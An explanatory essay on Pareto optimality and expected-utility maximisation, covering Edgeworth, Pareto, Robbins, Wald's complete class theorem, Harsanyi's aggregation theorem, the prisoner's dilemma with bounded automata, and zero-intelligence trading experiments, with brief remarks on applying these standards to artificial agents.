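# Pareto Optimality and Utility Maximisation as Standards of Rational Action, and What They Assume About Information and Computation

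## What do Pareto optimality and utility maximisation measure?

Pareto optimality is a standard for outcomes that affect several parties. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no available change would benefit one party without harming another. The standard is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist who wanted to assess how well an economy serves its members. Expected-utility maximisation is a standard for the choices of one agent who is unsure what will follow from them. It requires the agent to take the action whose possible results are best on average, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. This standard belongs to decision theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's ends. Researchers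 now apply both standards to artificial agents that plan, trade and negotiate, as well as to people and markets.

### Pareto improvements and the Pareto frontier

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, judged by each party's own preferences. Let u_i(s) be the utility of outcome s to party i, a number that is higher the more i prefers the outcome. Moving from s to s′ is a Pareto improvement when u_i(s′) ≥ u_i(s) for every party i, and u_j(s′) > u_j(s) for at least one party j. This is the weak form of Pareto improvement, while the strict form requires that every party be better off.

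An outcome is Pareto optimal, or Pareto efficient, if no feasible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes.

A small example shows how the definitions work. Two agents, A and B, share two indivisible items, X and Y. A values X at 8 and Y at 4, and B values X at 3 and Y at 9. Each agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the items it receives, or 0 if it receives nothing. No money changes hands. There are four ways to hand out the items.

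| Allocation | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets X, B gets Y | 8 | 9 | 17 | Yes |
| A gets Y, B gets X | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| A gets both | 12 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| B gets both | 0 | 12 | 12 | Yes |

Only (4,3) is not Pareto optimal. If A and B swap items there, both gain, so the move to (8,9) is a strict Pareto improvement. From each of the other three allocations, any change makes A or B worse off. An improvement can also be weak without being strict. Suppose A valued Y at 0 and held both items, so that A had 8 and B had 0. Giving Y to B would then raise B's utility to 9 and leave A's at 8.

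The Pareto criterion does not rank the three allocations on the frontier against one another. In a move from (12,0) to (8,9), A loses 4 units and B gains 9, and the criterion gives no way to weigh the loss against the gain. An allocation on the frontier also need not be a Pareto improvement on one off it. (12,0) is Pareto optimal and (4,3) is not, but moving from (4,3) to (12,0) is not a Pareto improvement because B loses 3 units. *The Paretian System*, a text on the history of economics, makes the same point about two people trading along a curve, and adds that the term "Pareto optimal" is purely descriptive. The criterion ignores fairness, so an allocation can be Pareto optimal even if B owns nothing. This is why the economist Amartya Sen, whom the text quotes, remarked that an economy can be Pareto optimal and still "perfectly disgusting".

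Summing utilities does rank the allocations, and (8,9) comes first with a total of 17. But the sum requires a common unit for A's and B's utilities, which the Pareto criterion does not. Tripling all of A's numbers leaves A's preferences unchanged, yet the totals become 33 for (24,9) and 36 for (36,0), so A should now get both items. If B's numbers are tripled instead, B should get both, by 36 to 35. The set of Pareto-optimal allocations stays the same in each case. No positive rescaling makes (4,3) the winner, because a Pareto improvement raises the sum whatever positive weights the parties carry. Choosing among the Pareto-optimal allocations therefore amounts to choosing how much weight to give each party.

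### Edgeworth, Pareto and Robbins

The idea is older than its name. In 1881 Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, asked where two people who bargain over two quantities will stop. One of his illustrations was Robinson Crusoe, who offers wages, and Friday, who offers labour. From most contracts picked at random, both men can gain by changing the terms, and Edgeworth reasoned that they will keep moving as long as one gains and the other does not lose. He gave the name "settlement" to a contract that the parties cannot all agree to vary. The line of such points he called the contract curve. Writing P and Π for the two men's utilities and x and y for the two quantities, he derived the condition

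(dP/dx)(dΠ/dy) − (dP/dy)(dΠ/dx) = 0.

In words, the directions in which each man would neither gain nor lose coincide at that point. If the men also want to move in opposite directions there, a small step that pleases one displeases the other. Edgeworth noted that the equation is necessary but not sufficient, since it also holds where both men would like to move the same way. He concluded that contract without competition is indeterminate, because bargaining takes the two men to the curve but something else must determine where on it they end up. The three unranked allocations of X and Y are a small example of the same problem.

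Edgeworth was willing to add up people's pleasures, and his book has a "Utilitarian Calculus" beside the economic one. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces Pareto's criterion through several versions, the earliest of which, in 1894, also added up individuals' "ophelimities". Ophelimity was Pareto's word for the capacity of a thing to satisfy somebody's desire. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's ophelimities are heterogeneous and cannot be added. Pareto then counted each person's gain or loss in amounts of a single good, which can be added, and asked whether the gainers could compensate the losers. He reached the definitive form in 1902, in a dispute with the mathematician Gaetano Scorza, and restated it in his *Manual* of 1906. In this form, any small move from a society's maximum of ophelimity benefits some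 members and harms others.

The modern definition is broader than Pareto's. He had small displacements in mind, but the criterion now compares an outcome with every feasible alternative, including those reached by swapping whole items.

Whether an outcome is Pareto optimal depends on which alternatives are feasible, and allowing compensation adds alternatives. Suppose the figures in the example were sums of money, and A, holding both items, could sell Y to B for 6. A would then have 14 and B would have 3, so both would be better off than at (12,0). The outcome (12,0) is therefore Pareto optimal if payments are ruled out, but not if they are allowed.

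Pareto came to the subject as a convinced free-trader, but the result did not support his politics. According to Mornati, he concluded that pure economics cannot show whether private property with free competition or a collectivist economy is the better way to reach the maximum. The criterion also does not rank the maxima. The contract curve contains infinitely many, as the encyclopedia article *Pareto Optimum* points out, and economics alone cannot identify the best. In 1913, Pareto turned to sociology for policy advice. There he let a government attach weights to citizens' judgments of one another's welfare, and he accepted that these weights were political.

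The British economist Lionel Robbins made the most influential case against comparing different people's satisfaction in *Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that moving pounds from the rich to the poor raises total utility because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. Robbins accepted that each extra pound means less to a person as they get richer, but he denied that this justifies comparisons between people. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers n to m can ask A or watch what A chooses, but they have no such test for whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, introspection cannot reveal what someone else feels, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins allowed that people make these comparisons every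 day and that it may be convenient to treat everyone as equally capable of satisfaction, but he argued that this assumption is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science.

Robbins's argument shows that choices do not reveal a common unit, which explains why tripling A's numbers leaves A's preferences unchanged but can change which outcome has the highest sum. It does not show that comparisons of utility between people can never be reasonable, and Robbins did not need that stronger claim. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a later reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Economists nevertheless moved towards his position. Scarantino, in *Values in Economic Science*, dates the birth of the "New Welfare Economics" to 1939 and counts the removal of interpersonal comparisons among its central innovations.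 The Pareto criterion suited that programme because it requires only each party's own ordering of the outcomes.

### Expected utility

Expected utility concerns one agent, so it does not require comparing people, but the agent must choose under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this problem in terms of acts, which the agent chooses; states, which are outside the agent's control; and outcomes, which result from the act and the state together. In its example, a walker who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without it has 10.

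The expected utility of an action a is the average of its utilities over the possible states, with the agent's probabilities as weights:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), summing over all states s.

Taking the umbrella yields 5 in either state, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. An action is dominated when some alternative does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and an undominated action is called admissible. The probabilities matter here because taking the umbrella is better in rain and worse in sunshine, so neither action is dominated.

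The formula assumes that choosing an action gives the agent no evidence about which state obtains. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when this assumption fails, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already decided whether to fill a box by predicting the agent's choice.

Unlike the Pareto criterion, the calculation needs more than an ordering of outcomes. If the utilities are changed to 4 for dry with the umbrella, 2 for wet and 8 for dry without it, the order is the same as before. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The distances between utilities therefore carry information about the agent, in particular about which gambles it would accept. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding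 a constant to all of them, never changes which action has the highest expected utility. Since they are arbitrary for each agent, A's 10 and B's 10 do not represent equal amounts of anything. The encyclopedia compares them to two A grades, one in differential equations and one in basket weaving.

Most decision theorists read the probabilities as the agent's degrees of belief and the utilities as a measure of its preferences, which need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls expected utility maximisation a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside whether the agent's values are good and its beliefs reasonable. For example, a walker who is certain of rain under a cloudless desert sky maximises expected utility by carrying an umbrella.

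### Outcomes and actions

Pareto optimality is a property of an outcome for several parties, while expected utility is a property of one agent's action, given that agent's beliefs. Asking whether an action is Pareto optimal makes sense only after two things have been added.

One way to judge an action is by what it brings about. Suppose A holds Y and B holds X, the allocation (4,3), and B has offered to swap. If A accepts, the result is (8,9) if B keeps to the offer and (4,3) if B backs out. A's action is the same in both cases, so judging it by its outcome partly judges B's conduct and anything else that affected the result.

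The assessor must also decide whose information counts. Suppose A suspects that X is broken, which would make it worthless to both parties, and puts the chance that it works at 0.4. A's expected utility from swapping is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.2, while keeping Y is worth 4 for certain, so A refuses. In fact, X works. A has turned down a strict Pareto improvement if we go by the facts, but if we go by A's beliefs, the swap was an expected loss of 0.8 for A and so not a Pareto improvement. On those beliefs, A would have been right to accept only if it had put the chance that X works above one half. Both descriptions are correct, and the definition of Pareto optimality doesn't specify which one an assessor should use when grading A.

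### Three meanings of "perfect information"

People who defend or attack these standards often say that they presuppose perfect information. The phrase covers at least three different things.

In game theory, perfect information means that each player, when its turn comes, knows every move made so far. Chess has this property, but poker does not because some cards are hidden. Complete information means instead that every player knows everyone's payoffs. Bidders in an open auction may hear every bid and still not know what the painting is worth to their rivals. In rock-paper-scissors, both players know the payoffs but choose without seeing each other's move. Theorists often model ignorance of payoffs as ignorance of an opening move by chance, which may be one reason the two terms get confused. Finally, an agent may know the true state of the world, meaning every fact that affects how its action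 will turn out. Backgammon players see the whole board and know what counts as winning, but they do not know the next roll of the dice.

In the swap, A has heard B's offer and may know exactly how much B wants each item, but A does not know the state, which here is whether X works.

Expected utility requires none of the three. An agent that has missed an earlier move, or does not know what its rival wants, can assign probabilities to the possibilities, as the walker does with the weather. If the agent knew the true state, that state would have probability 1, and maximising expected utility would simply mean picking the best result. Pareto optimality does not require the parties to know anything either. Whether (4,3) admits an improvement depends on what A and B prefer and on which allocations are feasible, even if neither of them has noticed the improvement. Only the assessor needs to know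 both parties' preferences. Perfect information is among the usual conditions of the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets reach Pareto-optimal allocations, but it is a premise about how parties reach the frontier, not part of the frontier's definition.

Expected utility maximisation assumes that an agent has a probability for every state and a utility for every result, and that it can calculate expected utilities before it has to act. Herbert Simon's notion of bounded rationality grew out of doubts about these assumptions. It describes reasonable choice with the information and computing capacity an agent actually has.

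## Why is Pareto optimality taken as a mark of rational action?

Decision theorists can apply Pareto's criterion to a single agent by replacing people with possible states of the world. An action then has a payoff in each state, just as an allocation has a payoff for each person. A dominated action is like an allocation that allows a Pareto improvement. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models*, accordingly treat "Pareto optimal" and "admissible" as synonyms.

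The case against dominated actions needs few premises. If an agent takes a dominated action while knowing of an alternative that dominates it, the agent does no better in any state than it would with the alternative, and does worse in at least one. No belief could justify the choice, so a critic can fault it without knowing what the agent believes. The argument holds only if the choice does not influence the state. A student misuses it if he skips revision because revising is unpleasant whether he passes or fails, since revising changes his chance of passing.

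The table shows the utility of four actions with and without rain. The last row is a fifth option, tossing a fair coin to choose between a and b, and p is the probability of rain.

| Action | Rain | Sun | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| b | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| d | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss between a and b | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Action c dominates d. No single action dominates c, because a is worse in sun and b is worse in rain. But the coin toss has an expected utility of 5 in either state, which is better than c in both. No probability p of rain makes c the best choice, because a has an expected utility of at least 5 when p is one half or more, and b has an expected utility above 5 when p is less than one half. Whenever one of these two facts is true of an action, so is the other, and the reason for this is the core of the case for Pareto optimality.

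### The separating line

We can plot each action as a point, with its payoff in rain on the horizontal axis and its payoff in sun on the vertical axis. Tossing a fair or weighted coin to choose between two actions gives a point on the line segment between them. If the agent can randomise freely, the available points form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. In the example, this set is the triangle with corners a, b and d, and c lies inside it.

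Now take any Pareto-optimal point x of a convex set. The points that would be better than x lie above it, to its right, or both. They also form a convex set, and none of them is available, or x would not be Pareto optimal. Between two convex sets with no point in common there is always room for a straight line, which may touch them both. Here the line must pass through x, because x is available and there are better points as close to x as one likes. Its equation has the form

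w_R × u_R + w_S × u_S = k,

where u_R and u_S are the payoffs in rain and sun, w_R and w_S are fixed weights, not both zero, and k is a constant. The available points lie on the side where the weighted sum is k or less, and the better points lie on the side where it is k or more. Neither weight can be negative. If w_R were, a large enough increase in the rain payoff would turn x into a better point whose weighted sum was below k, and that point would be on the wrong side of the line. So x has the highest weighted sum of all the available points. With more than two states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent takes the place of the line.

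In the example, with equal weights, the line is u_R + u_S = 10. The options a and b lie on it, as does every mixture of the two, while the sum is only 8 for c and 6 for d. If rain gets more weight than sun, a alone has the highest weighted sum.

The same reasoning applies to people, with one person's utility on each axis. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) note in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that the set of attainable utilities is convex if, for instance, all lotteries over social outcomes are feasible. They also explain that the converse can fail when some weights are zero. If all the weights are positive, every maximiser of the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because a Pareto improvement would raise the sum. But weights of (1, 0) ignore the second person, so an outcome can maximise the sum even if the second person could be made better off without harming the first.

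Requiring positive weights for everyone rules out these wasteful outcomes, but it can also rule out Pareto-optimal ones. Suppose the available points fill a quarter circle of radius 1. The corner (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, since no other point gives the first person as much, yet any positive weight on the second person moves the maximum away from the corner along the arc. Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. Each round breaks the ties left by the previous one, and the last round gives everyone a positive weight. An outcome is Pareto optimal exactly when some such sequence selects it. The problem does not arise for a finite list of actions and their mixtures, because these form a shape with flat sides, and positive weights then suffice for every Pareto-optimal point.

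The argument requires convexity. If the agent cannot randomise, c is Pareto optimal among the four actions, but no weights make it the maximiser.

### From weights to probabilities

Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1 without changing the ranking of actions. When the axes stand for states, the weights have the form of a probability distribution, and the weighted sum is the formula for expected utility. Every Pareto-optimal action in a convex set therefore maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

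The statistician Abraham Wald developed this idea into the complete class theorem. His options are decision procedures, which fix in advance what to do after each possible observation. A procedure's risk in a given state is its expected loss if that state is the true one. A Bayes procedure minimises the average risk under a given prior, which is a probability distribution over the states. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that for any procedure that is not Bayes, there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is no higher in any state.

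Wald's theorem has the most force against people who reject priors. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, describes frequentist statisticians as averse to prior distributions but willing to discard inadmissible rules. The theorem implies that a Bayesian with some prior could have chosen any of the rules they keep. *On Experiments* (2025) concludes that choosing an admissible algorithm means choosing a prior.

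Wald's result holds "under some weak conditions", which exclude some cases. For example, the set of attainable risks must include its lower boundary. Suppose an agent may name any number below 10 and receives that amount in every state. Whatever number it names, a higher one is available and dominates it, so no action is admissible. Infinitely many states require further conditions. In Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's version, the states must form a compact set (on a number line, for example, a finite interval that includes its endpoints) and each procedure's risk must vary continuously with the state. When these conditions fail, an admissible procedure may be only a limit of Bayes procedures, or it may minimise a weighted sum whose weights have an infinite total and so cannot be probabilities.

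In Rougier's statement of the theorem for finitely many states, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for a prior that is positive everywhere. This is correct for mixtures of finitely many rules, but with infinitely many rules, the corner of the quarter circle is a counterexample. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) corrects the statement by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Every admissible rule in a convex set is then Bayes for a prior that gives each state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability.

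The theorem also assumes that the agent already averages over undisputed chances, such as those of a coin, because each risk is itself an expectation over them. The coin toss beats c only for an agent that values an even chance of 10 or 0 at 5. If the payoffs were in pounds and the agent's utility were the square root of the money, the toss would have an expected utility of about 1.6 in either state and c would have a utility of 2, so c would be a sensible choice. Wald's theorem shows that an agent that averages over known chances and avoids dominated procedures also chooses as if it had probabilities for unknown states, such as the weather.

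This is a strong result from modest premises. In *Complete Class*, abramdemski (2018) considers it a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the better-known arguments from axioms or sure-loss bets. He also values it as a link between individual and group decisions, since the same style of argument supports utilitarianism.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The separating line gives weights for each Pareto-optimal outcome, and these may differ between outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) found a single set of weights that applies to every comparison, but he needed stronger assumptions. He began *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by granting that the old idea of welfare as a sum of utilities had not withstood the Pareto school's criticism, then derived a weighted sum from the Pareto criterion.

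Suppose that every member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that a planner who judges on the group's behalf does so too. Suppose also that whenever all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent as well. In the notation of Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, the planner's utility for an outcome x must then be

u₀(x) = Σ a_i × u_i(x) + b, summing over all members i,

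where the weights a_i and the constant b are the same for every outcome. If the planner also sides with any member who has a preference when nobody has the opposite one, positive weights will always do.

A group of two members, A and B, is enough to see why. Let outcomes K, L, M and N give them utilities of (10,0), (0,10), (4,4) and (6,6). A coin toss between K and L has an expected utility of 5 for each member, and so does a toss between M and N. Both members are indifferent between the tosses, so the planner must be too, and therefore

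u₀(K) + u₀(L) = u₀(M) + u₀(N).

Once the planner has assigned numbers to K, L and M, the number for N follows by the same arithmetic that gives each member 10 + 0 − 4 = 6. The three numbers determine A's weight, B's weight and the constant, and the resulting formula also fits N. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove the general case this way, removing dependent outcomes such as N one at a time. They mention that a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof prompted a series of new proofs. Nascimento extends the theorem to planners who depart slightly from unanimous preferences, showing that if the planner never ranks a unanimously preferred option more than ε below its rival, the planner's utility lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum.

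The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the planner maximises expected utility, which is open to dispute. Someone who must give a single kidney to A or B, and considers them equally deserving, may still think it fairer to toss a coin than to hand it to A. A planner who maximises expected utility cannot think so, because the toss has the same expected utility as either result. Harsanyi also assumes that the members agree on probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) recounts that the theorem no longer holds when their beliefs differ.

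Harsanyi did not determine the weights, but Peitler and Schlag do so by adding further axioms, including one that requires the planner to treat individuals alike. The planner then scales each person's utility from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best and adds up the results. For the two agents who shared items X and Y, giving each agent the item it valued more produces the allocation (8,9). This scores 8/12 + 9/12, or about 1.42, while giving everything to either agent scores 1. Tripling A's numbers no longer changes the result. But the scale depends on which options count, and Peitler and Schlag derive one version that uses only the feasible options and another that uses every conceivable one.

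### *Machina economicus*

AI researchers took much of this framework from economics. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, a review in *Science*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) describe their field as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the "mythical perfectly rational agent" of neoclassical economics. They call this artificial agent *machina economicus*. Economists have long known that people fall short of the ideal, and Parkes and Wellman suggest that normative economic theory may be more relevant to artificial agents than to people, because machines may satisfy its assumptions better. If so, designers could write rules for markets of AIs that would not suit markets of people.

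Parkes gave an example in an interview for Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*. Economists proved long ago that a market designer can consider only rules under which participants do best by reporting their preferences truthfully. Few human institutions ask people for their preferences so directly, but search engines ask advertisers to enter their goals and budgets, and algorithms handle the rest. Researchers had effectively solved a two-player version of poker after decades of work, but Parkes expected full rationality to remain out of reach in many complex settings.

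The claim is therefore comparative. It is most convincing for programs whose designers write down an objective and a probability model, since calculating expected utility requires both. The developers of a large language model write down neither for its decisions, so finding out whether its choices fit any utility function requires testing them for consistency.

### What a pass or a failure reveals

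The complete class theorem guarantees that some probabilities make an admissible action best, but those probabilities may be absurd. For example, a rule for estimating the temperature might ignore an imprecise thermometer and always report 7 degrees. If the loss is the squared error, this rule is admissible, because it makes no error when the temperature is 7, and any rule that sometimes reported another figure would sometimes be wrong at that temperature. The rule is optimal for an agent that is certain the temperature is 7 degrees before reading the thermometer.

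An admissible choice also does not show that the agent had any such probabilities in mind, since a program that picks a or b at random always passes the test. The test also becomes easier to pass as the number of states grows, because a dominating action has to do at least as well in all of them. If two actions have payoffs drawn independently at random in each of 20 states, the chance that the first beats the second in every state is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

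The same holds for groups. Giving both X and Y to A even maximises a weighted sum with positive weights if A's share of the total weight exceeds 9/13, or about 69 per cent. An adviser who always recommended giving everything to the same client would always meet this criterion.

The analogy between states and persons fails at this point. An observer who knows what evidence the agent has seen about rain can call its implied probabilities unreasonable, but no such measurement would show that A deserves 70 per cent of the weight.

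Failing the test can be much more informative. An agent that takes d when it knows that c is on offer, and knows what both pay, has made a mistake whatever it believes about the weather. Both pieces of knowledge matter, and in practice a dominating option can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate several unknown quantities from one noisy measurement of each, with independent errors that follow the bell curve and have a variance of 1. The obvious estimates are the measurements themselves. But when there are three or more quantities, as Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi explain, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are. It shrinks all d measurements towards zero by multiplying them by

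1 − (d − 2)/(sum of the squared measurements).

For measurements of 2, 2 and 1, the factor is 1 − 1/9, so the estimates become about 1.78, 1.78 and 0.89. The result caused so much consternation that Rougier suggests calling it "Stein's bombshell". Statisticians who had used the plain measurements until then had been using a dominated rule, but this was hardly poor judgement, since nobody had shown them a better one. The James–Stein estimator is also inadmissible.

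Rougier adds that knowing a rule is inadmissible does not by itself justify replacing it with any particular admissible rule. Some rule dominates it, but a given admissible rule may be much worse in the states that matter, just as moving from (4,3) to the Pareto-optimal (12,0) would leave B with nothing. In a footnote, he also assumes that the rules being compared take about the same effort to compute. If an agent needs an hour to discover c but must choose within a minute, c is not really available, and d may be the best it can do.

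## Do rational agents reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, and only they?

When an outcome depends on two agents' choices, both can avoid every dominated action and still end up off the Pareto frontier. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Agents that choose almost at random can also end up very close to the frontier, and the best-known case is a market experiment from 1993.

### The prisoner's dilemma

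The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who must each decide, without conferring, whether to betray the other. In the general form, A and B each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Three of the four outcomes are Pareto optimal. Moving from (5,0) to any other outcome leaves A worse off, moving from (0,5) leaves B worse off, and moving from (3,3) leaves at least one of them with less than 3. Only (1,1) allows a Pareto improvement, because both players prefer (3,3).

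Yet the players' reasoning leads both to defect, which gives (1,1). If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

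The two uses of Pareto's criterion therefore conflict. If A treats B's choice as an unknown state, like the weather, cooperating is a dominated action and A should reject it. But if both players reject it, they reach the one outcome that the criterion rules out when applied to people. Neither player has misjudged its own interests, and neither can reach (3,3) alone.

### A known number of rounds

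Rational players who know which round is last still defect in every round, even though repetition seems to deter defection through the risk of retaliation. Suppose A and B play 100 rounds and both know that the hundredth is the last. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so both defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to the first.

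A slightly different argument covers every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Suppose the players sometimes cooperate in some equilibrium, and consider the last round in which either of them does. A player who cooperates in that round could gain at least 1 by defecting instead. If it also defected in every later round, it would get at least 1 per round, which is no less than it would have got anyway. It can therefore gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. So in every equilibrium both players always defect, and each ends the game with 100 points when both could have had 300.

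People in experiments do better than this and sometimes cooperate. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) explains their behaviour by incomplete information, meaning that the players may be unsure of each other's options, motives or behaviour. In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman proposed another explanation, which keeps complete information and strict utility maximisation but limits the players' memory.

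### Neyman's theorem

Neyman modelled each player's strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, which limits what it can keep track of. Each state specifies an action, and the current state and the opponent's latest action determine the next state. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that without such a limit, writing down the number of strategies for 100 rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

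A small case shows how limited memory can help. An automaton with two states can cooperate until its opponent defects and then defect for ever. Suppose A and B both use this strategy for 100 rounds, so that each gets 300. A's only profitable change is to defect in round 100 and not before, which would bring it 302. But B's behaviour looks the same in every round until then, so A's automaton must count the rounds itself, and this takes 100 states. With 99 states, the latest it can first defect is round 99. It then gets 5 and 1 in the last two rounds, which is no better than 3 and 3. If neither player may use more than 99 states, cooperation throughout is therefore an equilibrium. (Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, would not work with these payoffs. A 50-state automaton could defect in rounds 50 and 100, gaining 2 each time and losing only 3 to retaliation in round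 51.)

Neyman's theorem is stronger, because it allows automata that can easily count the rounds. Let T be the number of rounds and k any positive whole number. If T is large enough and each player's limit lies between T^(1/k) and T^k states, the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. For k = 10, the players average at least 2.9 per round, even with as many as T¹⁰ states. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, so the players choose their automata at random, with fixed probabilities.

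Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result in 1994 to other two-player games whose payoffs are rational numbers. Their result covers any outcome that gives each player more than the opponent could hold it down to. Neyman later stated a general version in which only the player with the smaller memory needs a limit, and its number of states must grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. If both automata may be exponentially large, defection is again the only equilibrium outcome.

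Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat the theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality, since each player chooses the best program its memory can hold, rather than the best action in each round. The players still maximise utility. Because neither player can exploit the final round, both do better than players with unlimited memory could.

However, the theorem shows only that limited players can cooperate. With these payoffs, the same conditions also support equilibria close to every other feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least 1, including (1,1). *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation is usually sustained by "exhausting" the machine, which means that the players follow a pattern so complex that keeping up with it takes all their computing power. This method is fragile because the pattern would collapse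 if noise corrupted some of the moves.

### Agents that can predict or read each other

The argument for defecting in a single round assumes that A's choice is no evidence about B's. That assumption is doubtful if A and B are copies of the same program facing the same situation. Suppose A thinks that B will match its choice with probability p, whichever choice A makes. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the choice, so cooperating has an expected utility of 3p and defecting has p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7.

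Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because A's choice does not cause B's. They argue that A gets more by defecting, whatever B does. Under functional decision theory, an agent instead chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure runs. Two agents who follow this theory and know that they share a procedure will therefore cooperate. But agents who both follow the theory may still defect if each doubts that the other does.

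Agents that can read each other's code can avoid this dispute. Suppose A and B both submit a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each then gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, and the same holds for A, so neither player has a reason to switch.

This works only if each program reads the code that will actually run and neither player can replace its program afterwards. Requiring identical text is also very strict, since one extra blank line would cause defection. More flexible programs could look for equivalent behaviour, but they would have to establish that equivalence. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

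### Traders with "zero intelligence"

For the converse case, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named random prices. The idea came from a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that his students had written trading programs and wanted their teachers to enter one too, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code.

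Their markets had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Each buyer knew only what each unit was worth to it, and each seller knew only what each unit would cost it. They traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers offers at any time. When a bid equalled or exceeded an offer, the two parties traded at whichever price had come first.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes Gode and Sunder's comparison of human traders with two kinds of trading program, under five patterns of supply and demand. Unconstrained programs chose prices at random from the whole numbers 1 to 200, even if the trade would lose them money. Constrained programs also chose at random, but only from prices that would not cause them a loss. The human traders were graduate business students. Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is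 the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

| Traders | Choice of price | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained programs | Random | No more than about 90% |
| Constrained programs | Random, but never at a loss | About 99% |
| Business students | Their own judgement | About 99% |

If traders value only money and goods, and can pay one another, an efficiency of 100 per cent is the same as Pareto optimality. Any shortfall is money that someone could have gained without anyone else losing any. The constrained programs therefore came very close to the frontier without maximising, remembering or learning anything. Sunder had not expected this, and he and Gode spent months looking for a software bug that would explain it. According to Ladley, a later study extended the experiment to Edgeworth's setting of two goods, where random traders reached Pareto-efficient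 allocations on the contract curve.

The ban on losses alone does not explain the result. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible total gain is 24 − 9 = 15, which comes from matching the three highest-value purchases with the three lowest-cost sales. But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, each of the five trades gains only 1, for a total of 5, or 33 per cent of the maximum.

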